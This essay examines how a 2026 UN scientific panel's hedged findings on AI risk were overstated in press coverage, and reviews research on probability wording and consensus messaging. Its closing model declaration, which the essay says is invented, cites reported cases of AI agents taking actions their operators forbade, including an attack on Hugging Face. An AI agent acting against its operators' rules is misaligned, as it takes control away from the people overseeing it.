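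The IPCC's guidance lets authors omit a probability that the evidence cannot support. The panel could have written: "Experts disagree about whether this gap will cause a catastrophe (limited evidence, low agreement), and we do not assign a probability." This wording is less dramatic than the original, but a teacher who read it would know to present the claim as contested.

### What happened to the UN panel's words

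The panel's report came out on 1 July 2026 with a press release, remarks by Secretary-General António Guterres and a press conference. Some of the findings reached the public in more certain terms than the panel had used.

In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio says that "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. The report's own statement about guarantees is narrower. It says there is no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, which they can fail to do without causing a catastrophe.

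The press release presented the sentence about the lack of guarantees as Bengio's own words. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, a Reuters story, attributed it to the panel in its first sentence and quoted Bengio further down. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* called it the conclusion of the scientific assessment. These attributions made a statement by one co-chair seem to have the support of 40 scientists. Neither headline made catastrophe sound more probable, since "may" and "could" are as weak as the panel's own wording.

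The National instead left out the word "catastrophic", reporting that the world has "no assurances" that AI can be prevented from causing harm. Hardly anyone disputes that version, since AI already causes harm. The Jerusalem Post gave its article the inaccurate page title *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, probably by shortening a sentence about AI outpacing scientific understanding. Its separate title for links on Twitter (now X) was accurate.

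News reports dropped the qualifications from a second finding. The panel cited one study in which the length of "certain software tasks" that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months, and added that agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". The subheading of The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) says that "AI task complexity is doubling", which replaces length with complexity and applies the result of one study of software tasks to AI in general. UN News' *‘The science is here’* lists among the panel's warnings that agents "will soon complete" such tasks, but omits the "if" clause.

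UN News belongs to the United Nations, so journalists were not responsible for all of the lost caution. On its website, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its central warning is that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities, which suggests that they will never catch up. The panel's report describes the present, saying that AI development "is already exceeding" the capacity to manage risk.

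Officials also made the report sound more final than it was. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres said, "The science is here. We can no longer say we did not know." That is fair for sexual deepfakes, but not for the effects on jobs or the extent of biological misuse, where the panel said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Guterres did call the report preliminary. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in the press release that the realities of unequal benefits and displaced workers were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But the panel had reviewed existing studies in about six weeks and not repeated any of them.

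Ressa overstated the agreement when she told reporters, according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, that the report was "the minimum we all agree on". Under the report's disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point.

Bengio restored some of the uncertainty at the same press conference, saying that AI companies might "hit a wall" next month or might continue to make exponential progress, and that he was agnostic about forecasts of AI systems that improve themselves. A second Reuters story, which The Standard published as *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, attributed the remark about guarantees to Bengio alone. Xinhua's headline, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), did not mention risk.

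Ressa observed that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and lose to louder ones. An assessment body can't write every headline, but it can have its authors approve the press release as carefully as the report and supply an accurate short version.

### What people think "very likely" means

Readers can misunderstand an exact quotation from a report even when the report defines its probability terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers got no explanation of the terms, some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw numbers beside the words. Many interpreted "very likely" as well below the IPCC's 90% threshold, and their existing views on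 climate change influenced their answers.

Budescu and his colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). Participants again gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The results were similar across languages.

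If people read AI reports the same way, calibrated words without numbers would make strong findings sound weaker and remote dangers sound more probable. The IPCC's scale is also too coarse for rare disasters, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, which could justify very different policies. In the forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%. The same label would cover that forecast and one several thousand times smaller. A panel that can defend such estimates should publish the numbers.

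Van der Bles and colleagues found that stating uncertainty as a numerical range reduced public trust only slightly, if at all, while vague verbal statements reduced it more. Their paper, *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, one of them on the BBC News website. The findings are relevant to assessors who may worry that admitting uncertainty will lose them the public's trust. However, the experiments concerned subjects such as unemployment and migration, and people might react differently to a forecast of catastrophe.

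### What happens when people hear that scientists agree

A *consensus message* states the share of experts who accept a claim, as in "97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change". To test its effect, researchers usually show the message to one randomly chosen group and something unrelated to another, then ask both groups how many scientists they think agree and what they themselves believe.

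Van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments that tested messages about scientific agreement on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022). A single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their own belief in the facts by 0.12. The average person who saw a message gave a higher estimate of agreement than about 71% of those who did not, and believed the facts more strongly than about 55% of them. Too few of the experiments covered vaccination to draw a conclusion about it.

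*A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024) tested two messages on 10,527 people recruited online. One reported the 97% scientific agreement that climate change is human-caused, and the other added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis.

| Effect of the 97% message | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|
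| More accurate estimates of scientific agreement | 0.47 |
| Stronger beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| More worry | 0.05 (possibly zero) |
| More support for public action | No direct effect |

Telling people that experts also agree there is a crisis made no difference. This is weak evidence that, for AI, adding a judgement of seriousness to a finding of fact may not persuade more people. It also suggests that ending a duty of balance would do more to correct audiences' beliefs about expert opinion than to change what audiences want governments to do.

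Quoting an expert from each side can make it harder for the public to see how far experts agree. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants exactly how many economists agreed or disagreed with various statements. Compared with participants who saw only these counts, those who also read a comment from an economist on each side were worse at distinguishing the issues on which economists largely agreed from those on which they were divided. A broadcaster who interviews a lone dissenter may therefore not remove the false balance entirely by stating the numbers.

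Nobody appears to have published a test of a consensus message about AI risk. The closest research is by Hoes and Gilardi, who found that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about AI's present harms, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. But those headlines did not report how many experts agreed, so the results cannot show how people would respond to a statement of consensus.

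An inexpensive survey experiment could test whether a sentence on what remains disputed keeps readers from overestimating how much experts agree. Researchers could tell one group that experts agree that AI agents sometimes break rules, tell a second group the same thing with the added sentence, and tell a third group nothing. They would then ask all three groups what experts believe about both rule-breaking and catastrophic loss of control. If the first group wrongly concluded that experts also agree about catastrophe and the second did not, that would show the added sentence helps.

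### Authority and backlash

One objection to consensus messages is that they encourage people to defer to experts without giving them any reasons. Warren Pearce and colleagues argued in *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (2017) that stressing the level of agreement also distracts from the arguments about values and policy that people need to have. The experiments cannot fully resolve these objections, because a false consensus message might persuade people as well as a true one.

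Most people have to rely on experts for claims they cannot check, whether about viruses or AI agents. Their trust is reasonable if the agreement rests on independent evidence, which they can judge better if the message describes that evidence. The small effects on belief also suggest that people do not simply adopt whatever view they hear scientists hold. The objection is much stronger against a message such as "experts agree that AI is dangerous", which would use real agreement about one risk to win acceptance for another.

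A second objection is that messages about consensus will harden the views of people who distrust scientists. *Rational Irrationality* (2016), by John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky, provides some evidence for this. A message about the climate consensus reduced acceptance of human-caused warming among Americans who strongly supported free markets. In Australia it had no such effect, and slightly narrowed the gap in acceptance between people with different views of the market.

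In the larger study, Većkalov and colleagues found instead that the messages worked better on right-leaning people and on those with less trust in climate scientists, partly because these people had underestimated the agreement to begin with. On present evidence, backlash is not the usual response, although it may occur in particular groups. However, the participants volunteered online and answered right after reading one message, so the study provides little evidence about how people respond when they hear the same message for years from politicians they dislike.

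Views on AI risk may not divide people along the same political lines as views on climate change, so findings about how the public responds to statements of climate consensus may not transfer easily to AI. Audiences may also distrust experts who work for AI companies, so a declaration should state who agrees and who employs them.

### A model declaration

The declaration below concerns the claim that AI agents sometimes take actions their operators have forbidden. It cites real incidents and tests, but the panel, its vote and its annex are invented. The review date matches the date of the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN panel's next annual report is due to inform.

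| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI agents sometimes take actions that their operators have forbidden. |
| Confidence | Very high (robust evidence, high agreement). OpenAI and METR separately investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported another case in September, and the UK AI Security Institute observed attacks outside the assigned task in simulated tests. The finding does not depend on any one of these sources. |
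| Who agrees | 38 of our 40 members, including three of the four whom AI companies employ. The other two members think that some operators' instructions were too unclear to count as prohibitions. Annex A contains their signed reasons. |
| What remains disputed | How often agents do this in ordinary use, why they do it, and whether more capable agents could cause a catastrophic loss of control. We make no finding on these questions or on what governments should do. |
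| Review | May 2027. We will review the claim sooner if independent researchers find a serious error in the incident reports. |
| Short version for the press | "AI agents sometimes break their operators' rules, panel finds. Nobody yet knows how often." |
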